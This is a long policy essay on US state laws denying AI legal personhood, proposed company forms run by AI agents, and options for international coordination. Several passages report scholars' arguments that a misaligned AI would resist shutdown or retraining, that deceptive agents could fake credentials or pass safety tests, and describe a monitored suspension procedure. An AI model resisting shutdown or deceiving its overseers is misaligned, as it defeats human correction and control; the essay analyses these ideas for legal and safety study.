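North Dakota and Tennessee changed the definition of "person" instead. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* (2023) defines the word as an individual, an organisation or a government body, and expressly excludes AI. A general definition governs how courts read the word in other statutes, but it does not stop legislators from passing a separate statute that gives an AI system rights.

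*Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) treats Idaho's and Utah's laws as true prohibitions but not North Dakota's. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts all four laws as bans. Liebman's distinction better describes their legal effect, although a judge in any of the four states would have trouble recognising an AI as a person without new legislation. AI Frontiers considers this restraint on judges the laws' main effect, since AI systems had no rights to lose.

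The Senate version of Tennessee's bill became Public Chapter 781 on 28 April 2026, according to the legislature's record as reproduced in FastDemocracy's *HB 849*, though some commentary still lists the bill as pending. *Tennessee*, a tracker by the law firm Orrick, gives 23 April as the date the law took effect. Before passing the bill, the Senate removed the parts that excluded AI from the definitions of "life" and "natural person", but the tracker describes the law as if it included them.

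No court has ruled on whether such laws are constitutional. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which brings cases on behalf of animals, challenged Utah's law in January 2025, arguing in part that it violated the separation of powers. According to Liebman, the trial court dismissed the case that May because the dispute was not suitable for a court to decide.

### Why Idaho's law covers rivers and farm animals

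Republican representative Tammy Nichols introduced Idaho's bill in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT's release. She was mainly worried about environmental and animal-rights campaigns. East Idaho News' *Bill would bar Idaho’s lands and animals from ‘personhood’* reported that the bill was meant to block attempts to protect animals or natural resources by giving them some of a person's rights. Nichols told senators that the agriculture industry had brought the issue to her because it feared for its business if farm animals became persons.

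AI fits this list because people own it. The Idaho Freedom Foundation analysed the bill as a matter of property rights, which it said include owning and controlling "animals, natural resources and technology". Personhood usually includes immunity from being owned, so granting it to any of these things could weaken the owner's rights.

Nichols acknowledged that nobody in Idaho was campaigning for nonhuman personhood and called her bill "proactive". Liebman quotes the examples she gave from elsewhere. One was an orangutan, evidently Sandra from Argentina, that had moved to Florida with an agreement that its foreign personhood would follow it. Another was a planned brothel in Texas that was supposedly about to give its robots workers' rights. Liebman considers such examples apocryphal, and no American court is known to have treated Sandra as a person. Still, the orangutan story shows that Nichols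 was worried about Idaho importing another jurisdiction's grant of personhood as well as making its own.

Utah's debate was also mostly about nature. The bill's sponsor, Walt Brooks, complained that lawyers and environmentalists were using personhood as a weapon, and mentioned a river in Brazil and an elephant in the Bronx Zoo. Opponents at the hearing wanted personhood for the shrinking Great Salt Lake. One cited a survey in which 60% of Utahns supported using rights of nature to protect the lake.

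In both states somebody pointed out that companies are nonhuman persons too. Nichols replied only that her bill would not interfere with them, and a Utah senator wrongly denied that companies have personhood at all. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* criticises the sponsors for treating personhood as a matter of human genetics while making an unexplained exception for companies. That is a fair criticism of the speeches, but the policy is easier to defend than the sponsors' reasons for it, because a legislature can coherently keep company personhood and refuse AI personhood on the grounds that only the first is useful.

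### Bills about consciousness, marriage and company office

Since 2025 most new bills have been about AI in its own right. They combine clauses with quite different effects:

- **No legal personhood.** All four enacted laws contain some version of this clause.
- **No consciousness.** Ohio's House Bill 469 would forbid treating any AI system as conscious, self-aware or having "similar traits of living beings". Bills in Missouri and Wisconsin have similar declarations.
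- **Specific bars.** The same three states' bills list things an AI system may not do, such as marry, own property, hold office in a company or be responsible for harm.

None of the enacted laws contains a consciousness clause or a list of specific bars. Tennessee's came closest, as the original text of the Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 837* (2025) also defined "life" to exclude machines and "human being" to include embryos from fertilisation. LegiList's *SB 837* reports that the Senate replaced these provisions with the single definition of "person" on 6 April 2026. Dropping the definition of "human being" kept the bill out of the abortion dispute, which may have helped it pass.

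Like a ceremonial grant of personhood, a consciousness clause is symbolic, because on its own it takes away no right and imposes no duty. The bar on AI systems holding company office would have the most practical effect. An AI system without personhood might still manage a company that is itself a legal person, as Argentina's bill and Delaware's draft would allow. The bar would make that arrangement unlawful in any company it covered.

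| Bill | Main contents | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio House Bill 469 | No personhood, no consciousness, specific bars | In a House committee in late November 2026 |
| Oklahoma | No personhood | Passed the House 94–2 in March 2026, but not enacted by September |
| Missouri | No sentience, specific bars | Not enacted by September 2026 |
| Wisconsin Assembly Bill 959 | No consciousness, specific bars | Not enacted by September 2026 |
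| Washington and South Carolina | Utah's list of eleven categories | Not enacted by September 2026 |

The Ohio Legislature's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood* shows that the Ohio bill was still in committee on 22 November. The legislature's two-year session ends in December, when unfinished bills lapse. Oklahoma's bill had far more support, but that state's legislature must adjourn by the end of May, so the bill has presumably lapsed too. Its sponsor could reintroduce it next year.

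### How the wording spread

The clearest case of copying is between Idaho and North Dakota. As introduced, North Dakota's *House Bill No. 1361* has Idaho's heading, "Personhood status", and lists "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects" in the same order. It also repeats, almost word for word, Idaho's unusual phrase protecting any "municipality, organization, corporation, or other legal or business entity", which two drafters are unlikely to have written independently.

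North Dakota's version added corporations and government bodies to the things that could not receive personhood. Taken literally, the bill would have prevented any new company from becoming a legal person, because it protected only existing ones. The House committee heard ten minutes of testimony and approved the bill the next day by 12 votes to 1. The Senate's judiciary committee then replaced the text with the definition that became law. If North Dakota had been learning from Idaho's experience, it would probably have noticed the problem sooner, because Idaho had just had to rewrite its own bill to protect companies.

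The North Dakota bill's sponsor, Cole Christensen, did not mention Idaho in his written testimony. In the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *2023 House Standing Committee Minutes* (2023), he traced the bill to a World Economic Forum article on nature as a legal person, which led him to examples of rivers with personhood. An advocacy group may have connected the two states. Irida TV's podcast episode *HISTORIC* says the Center for Self Governance promoted the North Dakota law, though this does not establish who drafted it.

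Utah's text became a second model. Bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri use its eleven categories and its definitions, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*. Washington's bill was also a response to a local vote. In November 2024, voters in Everett gave legal rights to the Snohomish River, and three months later the Republican Hunter Abell introduced the bill to oppose what he called "a radical, anti-development agenda". The bill covers AI because it copied Utah's list, which also includes weather and astronomical objects.

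Supporters and opponents of rights for nature list these laws in the same order. Mind Matters' *Utah Goes Up Against “Nature Rights”* (2024), which welcomed Utah's bill, called Utah the fourth state to restrict rights this way, after Ohio, Florida and Idaho. Debele, in *Utah Advances Anti-Rights of Nature Bill with Implications for Artificial Intelligence*, opposed the bill and named the same three predecessors. Ohio's and Florida's bans did not mention AI, so Idaho's law was the first to add AI to a campaign that had begun over lakes and rivers.

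Imitation explains this spread better than learning or competition. States couldn't learn from each other's experience because none had an AI person to study, and they had no registrations to gain by excluding AI. Party also mattered. By Liebman's count, Republicans voted 162 to 5 for the Idaho and Utah bills, and Democrats voted 34 to 3 against them. That fits DellaVigna and Kim's finding that state laws now spread mainly between states controlled by the same party. But the vote in North Dakota's Senate was unanimous, and only two members of Tennessee's House voted no. Many Democrats seem to have objected to the stronger prohibitions and their effect on nature more than to the exclusion of AI.

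### What the sponsors wanted

The widest survey of these bills is a 2026 study summarised in *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*. The researchers documented the text and background of each bill they found, and counted twelve states with such bills since 2022, four of which had enacted one. They also found near-identical passages, signs of coordination between states, and hardly any organised opposition or expert advice. The researchers think the bills are premature, but their count doesn't depend on that view. The count does combine two quite different kinds of proposal, declarations about consciousness and bans on personhood.

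The study identifies religious belief, accountability for harm and child safety as the main motives, and the sponsors' statements support this. Thaddeus Claggett, who sponsored Ohio's bill, appealed to the doctrine that only humans are made in the image of God. Mark Pody, the Senate sponsor in Tennessee, wanted a line between AI and "God-created life", according to Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). The announcement also mentions companies that had appointed robots as chief executives, attempts to run chatbots for public office, and teenagers who died by suicide after forming attachments to AI companions.

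Tennessee's law does little about these problems. A grieving family has the same claims against a chatbot company as before, because the chatbot wasn't considered a person before the law either. The law probably doesn't prevent AI chief executives. Tennessee's 2022 statute for decentralised organisations still lets software manage such an organisation, which is itself a legal person, and a court would normally apply that specific permission over a general definition of "person".

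Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, had a motive that fits it better. He told SAN, in *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, that companies should not be able to "shift off any accidents onto the AI". A ban on AI personhood does prevent companies from avoiding responsibility in that particular way.

### The case for excluding AI now

Maynard's point about accountability is the best argument for these laws. If a self-driving car were a legal person with its own liability, an injured pedestrian might have to sue the car instead of its maker, which is the moral hazard that European critics saw in electronic persons. Kalantry criticises the Idaho and Utah sponsors' reasoning but agrees with their conclusion for this reason. She adds that courts rarely let claimants hold the people behind a company liable, and might be just as reluctant to do so for the people behind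 an AI person.

The business scholars Siri Terjesen and Michael Ryall argue that legislators should settle the question of AI personhood before interest groups form around it. Company law offers some support for this, because once a state earns fees from a legal form and lawyers and investors depend on it, repeal meets organised opposition. Supporters of exclusion also fear that AI systems could use property and contracts to accumulate power, and that anyone able to copy such a system could create as many legal persons as they liked.

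The argument about timing applies less to the laws that have passed. The interests now forming are in companies run by AI, and those companies would own the property and sign the contracts themselves. Delaware could collect its annual tax on each of these companies, and firms could sell them compliance software, while every state kept its ban on AI personhood.

A ban on personhood also does not make anyone liable. A claimant still has to show which developer, owner or user was at fault. Kalantry describes a more direct approach in California, where a law stops defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. Defendants might otherwise use that argument, whereas no defendant in Idaho or Utah could have relied on AI personhood even without the bans.

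### The case against

Tony Rost, who directs the organisation The Harder Problem, objects in The Regulatory Review that none of these laws expires or requires a scientific review. He proposes that the bans expire after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that a review be compulsory if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has changed. His model is Britain's standing committee on animal sentience, which reports on whether government policy takes proper account of animals' welfare. The model is imperfect because the statute behind the committee defines which animals are covered.

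Rost overstates the problem when he calls the exclusions permanent, because a legislature can repeal any of them. But repeal takes time and political effort, and AI systems cannot vote for it. An expiry date would be a safeguard with little downside, because Maynard's protection against blame-shifting would stay fully in place until that date.

The objection to consciousness clauses is stronger. Researchers disagree about whether an AI system could ever be conscious, and a legislature cannot settle the question by vote. Rost cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25% to 30% chance of AI with some "inner experience" within a decade. These researchers mostly build AI rather than study consciousness, but their estimate is too high for a legislature to treat the matter as closed. No state has enacted such a clause, so the objection is more a reason to reject the Ohio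 and Missouri bills than a criticism of existing laws.

Rost also fears that officials and institutions might stop investigating a question that the law treats as settled. He compares this to a 1996 restriction on using federal money to promote gun control, after which funding for gun research fell by 96%. The comparison is weak because that restriction applied to a research agency's budget and the AI bills restrict no funding, as Rost acknowledges.

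AI Frontiers argues on practical grounds for keeping legal personhood available to AI. An advanced AI agent pursuing its own goals would need money and computing power. If it could own these and lose them in court, it might have a reason to obey the law, even if it had no feelings. AI Frontiers acknowledges that nobody knows whether this would work and says today's language models should probably not be persons. It favors narrow bans, such as on AI voting or marriage to an AI, which would prevent the most likely abuses without ruling out a limited legal status designed to impose liability.

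That is a reasonable case for narrower laws, but the present ones do little harm while no state wants to grant AI personhood. They would do more if a test elsewhere showed that some limited status helped victims, because courts in Idaho and Utah could not adopt the idea until legislators removed the ban.

### Could a Delaware AIC do business in Idaho?

Suppose Delaware enacts its draft law and an AIC, whose manager is an AI agent, wants to supply shops in Idaho. States normally accept companies formed elsewhere. But the second sentence of Idaho's section 5-346 preserves the personhood of any company or other entity "recognized by the laws of the state of Idaho as such" before 1 July 2022. No AIC existed then, so the section might seem to require Idaho to treat one as a nonperson.

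On the most natural reading, Idaho's ban does not apply to an AIC. Its first sentence covers "artificial intelligence", not companies that use AI as a manager. Under Delaware's draft, the company is separate from its AI agent. The company owns the property and owes the debts, and it can replace the agent and carry on. The second sentence of Idaho's ban only protects entities from losing a status that the first might otherwise take away, so an AIC needs that protection only if the first sentence applies to it.

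An opponent could answer that a company is an "inanimate object", which is also on Idaho's list. The history of the bill gives this argument some force. Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 647* (2022), the first draft, had no protection for companies. Nichols added it in the second draft, apparently because she had realised that the ban might otherwise affect them. If companies do need the protection, the date matters, and a court would have to choose between two readings of it:

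- The sentence protects only individual companies that existed before July 2022. Every Idaho company formed since then would have lost its personhood, a result so absurd that a judge would almost certainly reject it.
- The sentence protects kinds of company that Idaho recognised before July 2022. Ordinary corporations and LLCs would be safe, whenever they were formed, but a new kind might not be.

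An AIC would be a new kind of entity, since Delaware's draft gives it its own chapter. An AIC's lawyers could reply that Idaho already accepted foreign business entities in general before 2022, and that the phrase "other legal or business entity" is broad enough to include a new kind.

A court would also have to decide whether accepting a Delaware company counts as granting it personhood "in the state of Idaho". Delaware would have made the grant, and Idaho would only be recognising it. Utah's law forbids both granting and recognising, while Idaho's mentions only granting, which helps the AIC. But Idaho's legislature placed the section in a chapter on the parties to lawsuits, so the ban may be about who can appear in an Idaho court, wherever their status comes from. Nichols's story about the orangutan also suggests that she wanted to keep out personhood granted elsewhere. A witness in North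 Dakota had the same concern, warning that an AI system granted personhood in South Dakota would have rights across the border. Judges usually give such remarks much less weight than the text of the law.

In a later email to Kalantry, Nichols gave a reason that comes closer to applying to the AIC. She said AI personhood could confuse the law by putting machines on an equal footing with people and companies when they sue or make contracts. This reason still concerns the machine's own standing, and the AI agent would have no standing of its own under Delaware's draft.

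Before Delaware had drafted anything, the legal scholar Linda Halsey argued in a 2024 article, which Liebman summarises, that Idaho should repeal its ban on AI personhood because the ban conflicts with the personhood of "autonomous corporations" run by AI. The conflict is smaller if the ban does not apply to companies, which is how AI Frontiers reads all the exclusion laws. On that reading, the laws leave open whether a nonperson may run a corporation.

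The question would probably reach a judge because someone wanted to avoid an AIC's legal effects. An Idaho shop that had not paid an AIC for goods might argue that the AIC could not sue. A person injured by an AIC's product might argue that the AIC did not exist as a separate company in Idaho, so its owner should lose limited liability and pay. Federal constitutional law could complicate either case, because it limits a state's power to keep out-of-state companies from interstate trade.

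An AIC would probably win on the text, but its owner could not be certain until a court ruled. A cautious owner could sell to Idaho through an ordinary company and use the AIC only as a supplier. Idaho's legislature could remove the doubt by stating whether the section applies to companies managed by AI.

The other three states' laws raise fewer difficulties. North Dakota's definition of "person" includes organisations, which its code defines as including foreign companies and "any legal or commercial entity", according to Counsel Stack. Tennessee excludes only software and machines. Utah forbids recognising personhood in AI or an inanimate object but has no cut-off date for companies, so an AIC there would be in much the same position as any other new kind of company.

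A ban on AI systems holding company office, like the one in Ohio's bill, targets AI managers more directly. But who may manage a company is normally an internal affair, which Ohio leaves to the state where the company was formed. Unless Ohio's legislators expressly applied the ban to companies formed elsewhere, an AI agent that could not manage an Ohio company might still manage a Delaware company that sold to customers in Ohio.

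## Whether states should act alone, wait or coordinate

Governments deciding on the legal status of AI have received four kinds of advice. Some people want individual jurisdictions to experiment, while others want every jurisdiction to forbid AI personhood before any grants it. A third group would wait for better evidence and keep any law temporary. A fourth wants governments to agree on common rules before one jurisdiction's AI-run companies can operate in others. They disagree partly because people mix up a question about company law with one about the interests of AI systems.

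### A company form and protection for AI systems

The case for a legal form for AI-run businesses is practical, like the case for any other company, and doesn't depend on whether the AI agent has feelings. Protection for AI systems is a separate proposal, which makes sense only if some system has interests of its own, such as not suffering or continuing to exist. Such a system might need protection even if it didn't need to own property.

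Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, connect the two proposals to the old division between juristic and natural persons. A state creates companies and may dissolve them, but it may not legally cancel a human being's personhood. They conclude that an AI-run company raises no special problem of control, because the state's power to dissolve it already works as an off-switch. This conclusion goes slightly too far, because dissolving a company takes away its legal means of holding money, but the software that ran it can keep running.

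A state can also protect nonhumans without granting them personhood, as animal welfare laws do. In California, wrongly killing a dog can lead to jail, although it is a much less serious crime than murder. In *Debatable AI Persons*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel considers a similar status for AI systems that might or might not be persons.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, deliberately combine the two questions. They expect AI companies to build human-level systems whose goals differ from people's. In an interview, AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), Salib explains that the owner of such a system would normally switch it off or retrain it, and that either way it would achieve almost none of its goals. The system would therefore have a reason to resist, and people who expected resistance would have a reason to act first. To keep humanity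 safe, Salib and Goldstein recommend giving AI systems rights close to those a company has, namely to own property, make contracts and sue. They think these rights would give both sides more to gain from trade than from conflict. A right not to be harmed would do little in their model, because it gives an AI system nothing to trade with.

### Letting jurisdictions experiment

The American judge Louis Brandeis made the classic case for local experiments in 1932, when he wrote that a single state could try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". Nobody knows how AI-run companies will behave, so a test in one place could reveal problems while few such companies exist. Other legislatures could then copy the law or avoid it. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez make roughly this argument for Delaware's plan.

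*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives the most detailed design for such a company. It starts from the difficulty of working out which AI system caused an accident. In its example, a householder lets an AI assistant improve the home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI asks why the house has been using a defence contractor's network, and by then some of the agents no longer exist.

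Their answer is the "A-corp", or algorithmic corporation, which works as follows:

1. Identified human owners register the company, and a public registry records its digital key.
2. An AI manager receives the key, and only actions signed with it count as the company's.
3. The manager can give other AI agents narrower permissions, for example to make purchases of up to $100.
4. The company owns the money and computing power that its agents use, so courts can seize them to pay claims.

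A supplier could check an agent's signature and spending limit in milliseconds. The key would also link every signed action to a human owner. Arbel and colleagues predict that the AI manager would share control only with agents whose goals matched its own, because it could lose resources it needs by choosing carelessly. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money and disappear. The scholars acknowledge that this prediction is speculative, since nobody has run an A-corp and AI systems may be poor judges of one another's goals.

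The case for state experiments is weakest on Brandeis's condition that they pose no risk to the rest of the country. Delaware companies can sell in Ohio, so Ohioans would bear some of the risk of an experiment that their legislature never approved. Supporters can reply that AI agents already do business across state lines without a special legal form, and that experimenting is safest now, while the agents' abilities are limited.

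However, one state could not test the most important part of the A-corp, which is mandatory registration and verification. Arbel and colleagues argue that voluntary registration would fail. People can't always choose to deal only with registered agents, as when an AI-driven car hits a pedestrian. Deceptive agents could present false credentials, money launderers would prefer anonymity, and many ordinary businesses would rather not check. The law would therefore have to make AI agents register before taking significant actions and make businesses verify them. Delaware's programme would be voluntary, and the state cannot order a bank in Ohio to check an agent's key.

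Argentina's bill has a similar gap. Article 14 makes an automated company declare its automation in its charter and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) calls this "a label, not a leash", because the bill lacks a registry of keys and does not require disclosure of owners. The article considers Harari's objection to Milei justified as long as that gap remains, and suggests that registration would answer it.

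### Forbidding personhood first

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, want governments to refuse AI personhood of either kind. In *The Rights Monster* (2026), they argue that natural personhood requires a unified consciousness that lasts over time and can go well or badly for whoever has it. They think the architecture of current neural networks makes consciousness unlikely. Even if these systems were conscious, they would be hard to see as single, lasting individuals because they often work as swarms of copies.

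Hoel and Aguirre argue against AI-run companies because a small grant of rights would grow. An AI agent in charge of a company could use all the rights that companies have won over several centuries, including American companies' right to spend money to influence elections. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, adds that people see a person in a chatbot much more readily than in a company, and that AI systems can argue for further rights themselves. If AI systems ever gained the vote, their copies would soon outnumber human voters. He thinks Delaware's plan is the most likely start of this process.

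The paper recommends that humans keep control of AI systems. It also recommends registering them and making their decisions readable in court, so that nobody can use them to avoid liability. Its most unusual recommendation is to build "qualiaphobic" networks, with as little capacity for consciousness as possible, so that denying them personhood would not wrong them. Hoel develops this idea in a companion paper, *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026).

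A small grant might not grow as predicted. Companies have had legal personality for centuries without gaining the vote, and no river has used its status to demand more. Legislators can also write limits into a new legal form from the start. Hoel and Aguirre can answer that rivers don't lobby and that humans have always directed companies. Their argument is particularly strong in the United States, where the Supreme Court has protected companies' political spending under the Constitution since 2010. A state that created AI-run companies might be unable to bar them from spending on elections.

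Others support a ban because they distrust the people behind the machines. Brakel (2026), in *Should AIs be people too?*, makes the same moral-hazard objection that European critics made to electronic persons. Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, considers corporate rights the best analogy for robot rights and argues that corporate rights have mainly weakened the rights of workers, consumers and voters. The public seems to agree with opponents of AI personhood. Brakel cites a June 2026 poll in which 77% of registered American voters said AI should always be a tool controlled by humans, while 11% thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood.

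Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, gives legislators a reason to act early. Courts reason by analogy, so a judge could extend existing rulings on companies' rights to AI without any legislature voting for it. A ban on AI personhood would prevent this where it was passed, but would not stop another country from granting personhood. Existing bans also probably do not apply to companies that AI agents manage. Hoel and Aguirre's rule on human control would cover those companies if a country applied it to everyone doing business there, wherever they were registered.

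The two camps agree more about registration than their conclusions suggest. Arbel and colleagues would also register AI-run businesses and identify a human being behind each one. They would let that person own the company and leave its management to AI, whereas Hoel and Aguirre want a person in control.

### Waiting, and keeping laws temporary

The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, was more cautious in a 2025 discussion paper. Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality* reports that it was not clear to the commission that any AI system was advanced enough to warrant legal personality, but that it expected governments to consider the option more often as the technology improved. One reason to grant the status would be to settle who is liable for harm. Artificial Lawyer's *Should AI Be Granted ‘Legal Personality’?*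 (2025) points out that it might instead make liability less clear, if a law firm could blame a faulty contract on an AI system that had become a legal person.

Waiting would let legislators learn more before they decide. But Naaman and Pasquale (2026), in *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness*, argue that no test can settle whether a machine is conscious, because people would still have to interpret the result. A government that waited for scientists to agree on AI consciousness might therefore never decide. Evidence about AI-run companies is easier to gather, since unpaid debts and lawsuits can be counted, but some jurisdiction must first allow such companies to exist.

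Waiting is also safer if the law already establishes who is responsible for what AI agents do. Nay and the law professor Daniel Gervais separate this question from personhood. According to the law firm Jones Walker, they would reserve legal status for human beings and entities designated by law, and attribute an AI system's conduct to the developers, users or others behind it. A legislature could pass rules assigning responsibility now and leave personhood for later.

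Expiry dates suit bans much better than grants. When a ban lapses, the law again has no rule on the subject and nobody loses property, but when a law creating a company form lapses, existing companies may still have contracts, debts and employees. Delaware's draft does not solve this problem. A temporary grant needs rules for closing or converting each company, and money set aside for late claims.

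### Agreeing on common rules first

Supporters of common rules share LoPucki's worry about charter competition. *Self-Driving Corporations*, an article in the *Harvard Business Law Review*, also warns that such competition weakens lawmakers' ability to respond to companies run by algorithms. If common rules came first, no government would have to choose between protecting the public and keeping its registration fees.

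Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to need such rules because one of them might deal with firms in Singapore, Germany and Brazil in a single day. They propose that countries recognise one another's A-corps if the A-corps meet minimum standards. They accept that international agreement is slow and do not want the first A-corps to wait for it. They expect large economies to act first and others to converge on their rules.

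Governments could agree that each company must name a human owner and carry insurance, even if they disagree about whether software may manage a company. Limiting common rules in this way would help answer the usual objection that governments would be writing rules for companies that hardly exist, and that a bad international rule is harder to change than a bad state law.

A harder problem is the holdout, a jurisdiction that makes money by staying outside an agreement. If ten countries require expensive insurance, an eleventh can sell registrations to companies that want to avoid it, and its business improves as more of its competitors comply. Governments have tried at least five ways of coordinating company law and related rules, with very different results for holdouts.

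### Uniform laws and recognition treaties

In the United States, the Uniform Law Commission drafts acts that states may adopt. Its greatest success is the Uniform Commercial Code, which covers sales, loans and bank payments. Scott Meyer, one of the commission's Wyoming members, told legislators that every state had adopted the code because businesses want certainty, Citizen Portal reported. Louisiana left out the part on sales. A state has little reason to refuse the code, because unusual payment rules gain it nothing and make trade harder for its own merchants.

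Company law gives states the opposite incentive. About twenty states have adopted the Uniform Law Commission's revised LLC act of 2006, but Delaware has kept its own statute, which helps it attract companies. A uniform act on AI-run companies would not change the law in a state that kept its own statute for that reason. The commission has a study committee on AI, but its *Study Committees* lists the subject as state governments' use of AI.

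The United Nations has a model law on automated contracting, which covers contracts made by software but does not make the software a legal person. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission seeks to address legal uncertainty of AI-driven automated contracts*, reported that the European Commission was considering whether to build the model law into EU law or issue voluntary guidance. Automated contracting is a promising subject for a model law because a country would gain very little by leaving its businesses unsure whether their contracts were valid.

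Treaties on recognising foreign companies have mostly failed. A 1956 Hague convention needed five ratifications to take effect and received three. The six original members of the European Economic Community signed their own convention in 1968, but the Netherlands never ratified it. The European Court of Justice eventually achieved much of that convention's aim through *Centros* and the rulings that followed.

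Recognition treaties would also do little about a country that sold lax registrations. It would gladly sign, because the treaty would help its companies get recognised abroad. Article 13 of the Hague convention on trusts, which took effect in 1992, offers a useful safeguard. It lets a country refuse to recognise a trust whose important connections, apart from the trustee's location and the choice of law, are with countries that have no trusts. A similar clause for AI-run companies would let Germany refuse to recognise a company that had registered in Delaware but did all its business in Germany.

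### Market access as a condition

A country can instead set standards for anyone who wants to do business there, as port inspectors do for ships. The closest precedent for companies comes from banking. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International operated from London through companies registered in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and no single authority supervised all of it. Regulators closed the bank in 1991 after discovering an enormous fraud.

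Congress responded that year by requiring foreign banks to get the Federal Reserve's approval before opening branches in the United States. To approve a bank, the Federal Reserve generally has to find that its home country's authorities supervise its whole business. In 1992 the Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors, agreed on similar minimum standards and said a host country could refuse entry to a bank that did not meet them.

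Under these rules a holdout can go on issuing lax banking licences, but they are worth much less because they no longer give access to the largest markets. Arbel and colleagues also cite the Basel Committee's work as a model. But the method depends on having a point at which a company can be checked. A bank needs a licence before it can take deposits, while an AI-run company could sell software from abroad without anyone's permission. The law would therefore have to require payment firms and data centres to do the checking.

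### Ownership rules and the minimum tax

Rules on beneficial ownership require companies to identify the human beings who ultimately own or control them. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, requires its members to make this information available to investigators. It puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list", and banks elsewhere then tend to treat customers from those countries as riskier. Panama and the Cayman Islands reformed their rules and left the list in October 2023.

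The pressure worked on small financial centres that need access to foreign banks, but it could not force the same change on the United States, the largest financial market. FATF rated the country non-compliant on company ownership in 2016 but never put it on the grey list. The Corporate Transparency Act could have fixed the problem, but it no longer covers American companies. This matters for AI-run companies because Delaware is the leading candidate to register them.

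The global minimum tax is a clever way to deal with countries that hold out. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 that multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in each country. Suppose a group's subsidiary earns €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%. That country collects €5 million, and the parent company's country may collect the other €10 million. If the parent's country declines, other countries where the group operates can collect it.

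The low-tax country therefore no longer attracts the group by charging less, and only leaves €10 million for another government to collect. Ireland and Bermuda both introduced 15% taxes for large groups once they faced this choice. But the United States never adopted the agreed rules and threatened to retaliate against countries that applied them to American companies. In January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt American-based groups from the main top-up taxes, although countries can still tax the profits those groups earn locally.

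A host country could use the same method for insurance. If Delaware required AICs to carry $1 million of cover and Germany required $10 million, an AIC that wanted German customers would have to buy another $9 million. Registering in Delaware would then save it nothing on its German business, and Delaware would have less reason to keep its own requirement low. Germany would not need Delaware's consent, but its requirement, like the minimum tax, would be hard to maintain if the American government objected.

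### Switching off an AI system that has rights

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Harari and several others have warned that rights for AI could stop people from shutting down a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon accept that an AI system recognised as a natural person would probably have a right to continue existing. They argue, however, that switching it off does not violate this right if its operator saves its weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) and its current state, because the operator can restart the system later. Shutdown restricts the system's liberty, as quarantine restricts a human being's. Permanent deletion would need a much stronger justification.

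Under one proposed procedure, a trusted AI monitor without rights would suspend a system that showed signs of danger. A board of humans and AI persons would then review the case, with an agent representing the suspended system. The government would have to justify continuing the suspension at regular intervals, because a suspension that never ended would amount to deletion. American courts already weigh similar interests when they decide how much process the government owes someone: what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake, and the public interest.

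The argument holds as legal principle, since even fundamental human rights allow for quarantine. It applies less to the systems that safety researchers fear most. Alexander and Simon would recognise only systems with a strong tendency to act morally, so a system that could never be made safe would have no such rights, but a deceptive system might still pass the test. They add that a system has less reason to resist a reversible shutdown than deletion, which is plausible but depends on the system believing that the shutdown is reversible.

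### Which question needs common rules more

States need common rules for the company form of personhood more, and sooner, than for laws protecting AI systems. The company form can cross borders, and the jurisdiction that creates it collects the fees while outsiders bear much of any harm. A law protecting AI systems has neither feature. If France banned people from deleting certain systems on French servers, the ban would not bind anyone in Brazil, and France would earn no registration fees. Countries already have different animal welfare laws in the same way.

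Competition between countries could still reduce protection, because a developer can move its work to a data centre in a country with weaker rules much more easily than a farmer can move a herd. In that case, a common standard would help any AI systems that have interests. But governments would first have to agree on which systems do, and they have no accepted test for that. By contrast, they already know how to identify a company's owner and require insurance.

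Before any country recognised an AI system as a natural person, governments would need to agree on one protection: a way to ask one another to suspend a dangerous system, much as they now request the extradition of suspects. Without it, American officials might lawfully suspend a system while a copy continued to run on servers abroad, in a country that regarded suspension as a violation of the system's rights. Alexander and Simon mention that a government might deport AI persons who were not citizens instead of detaining them, but this would only move the danger to another country.
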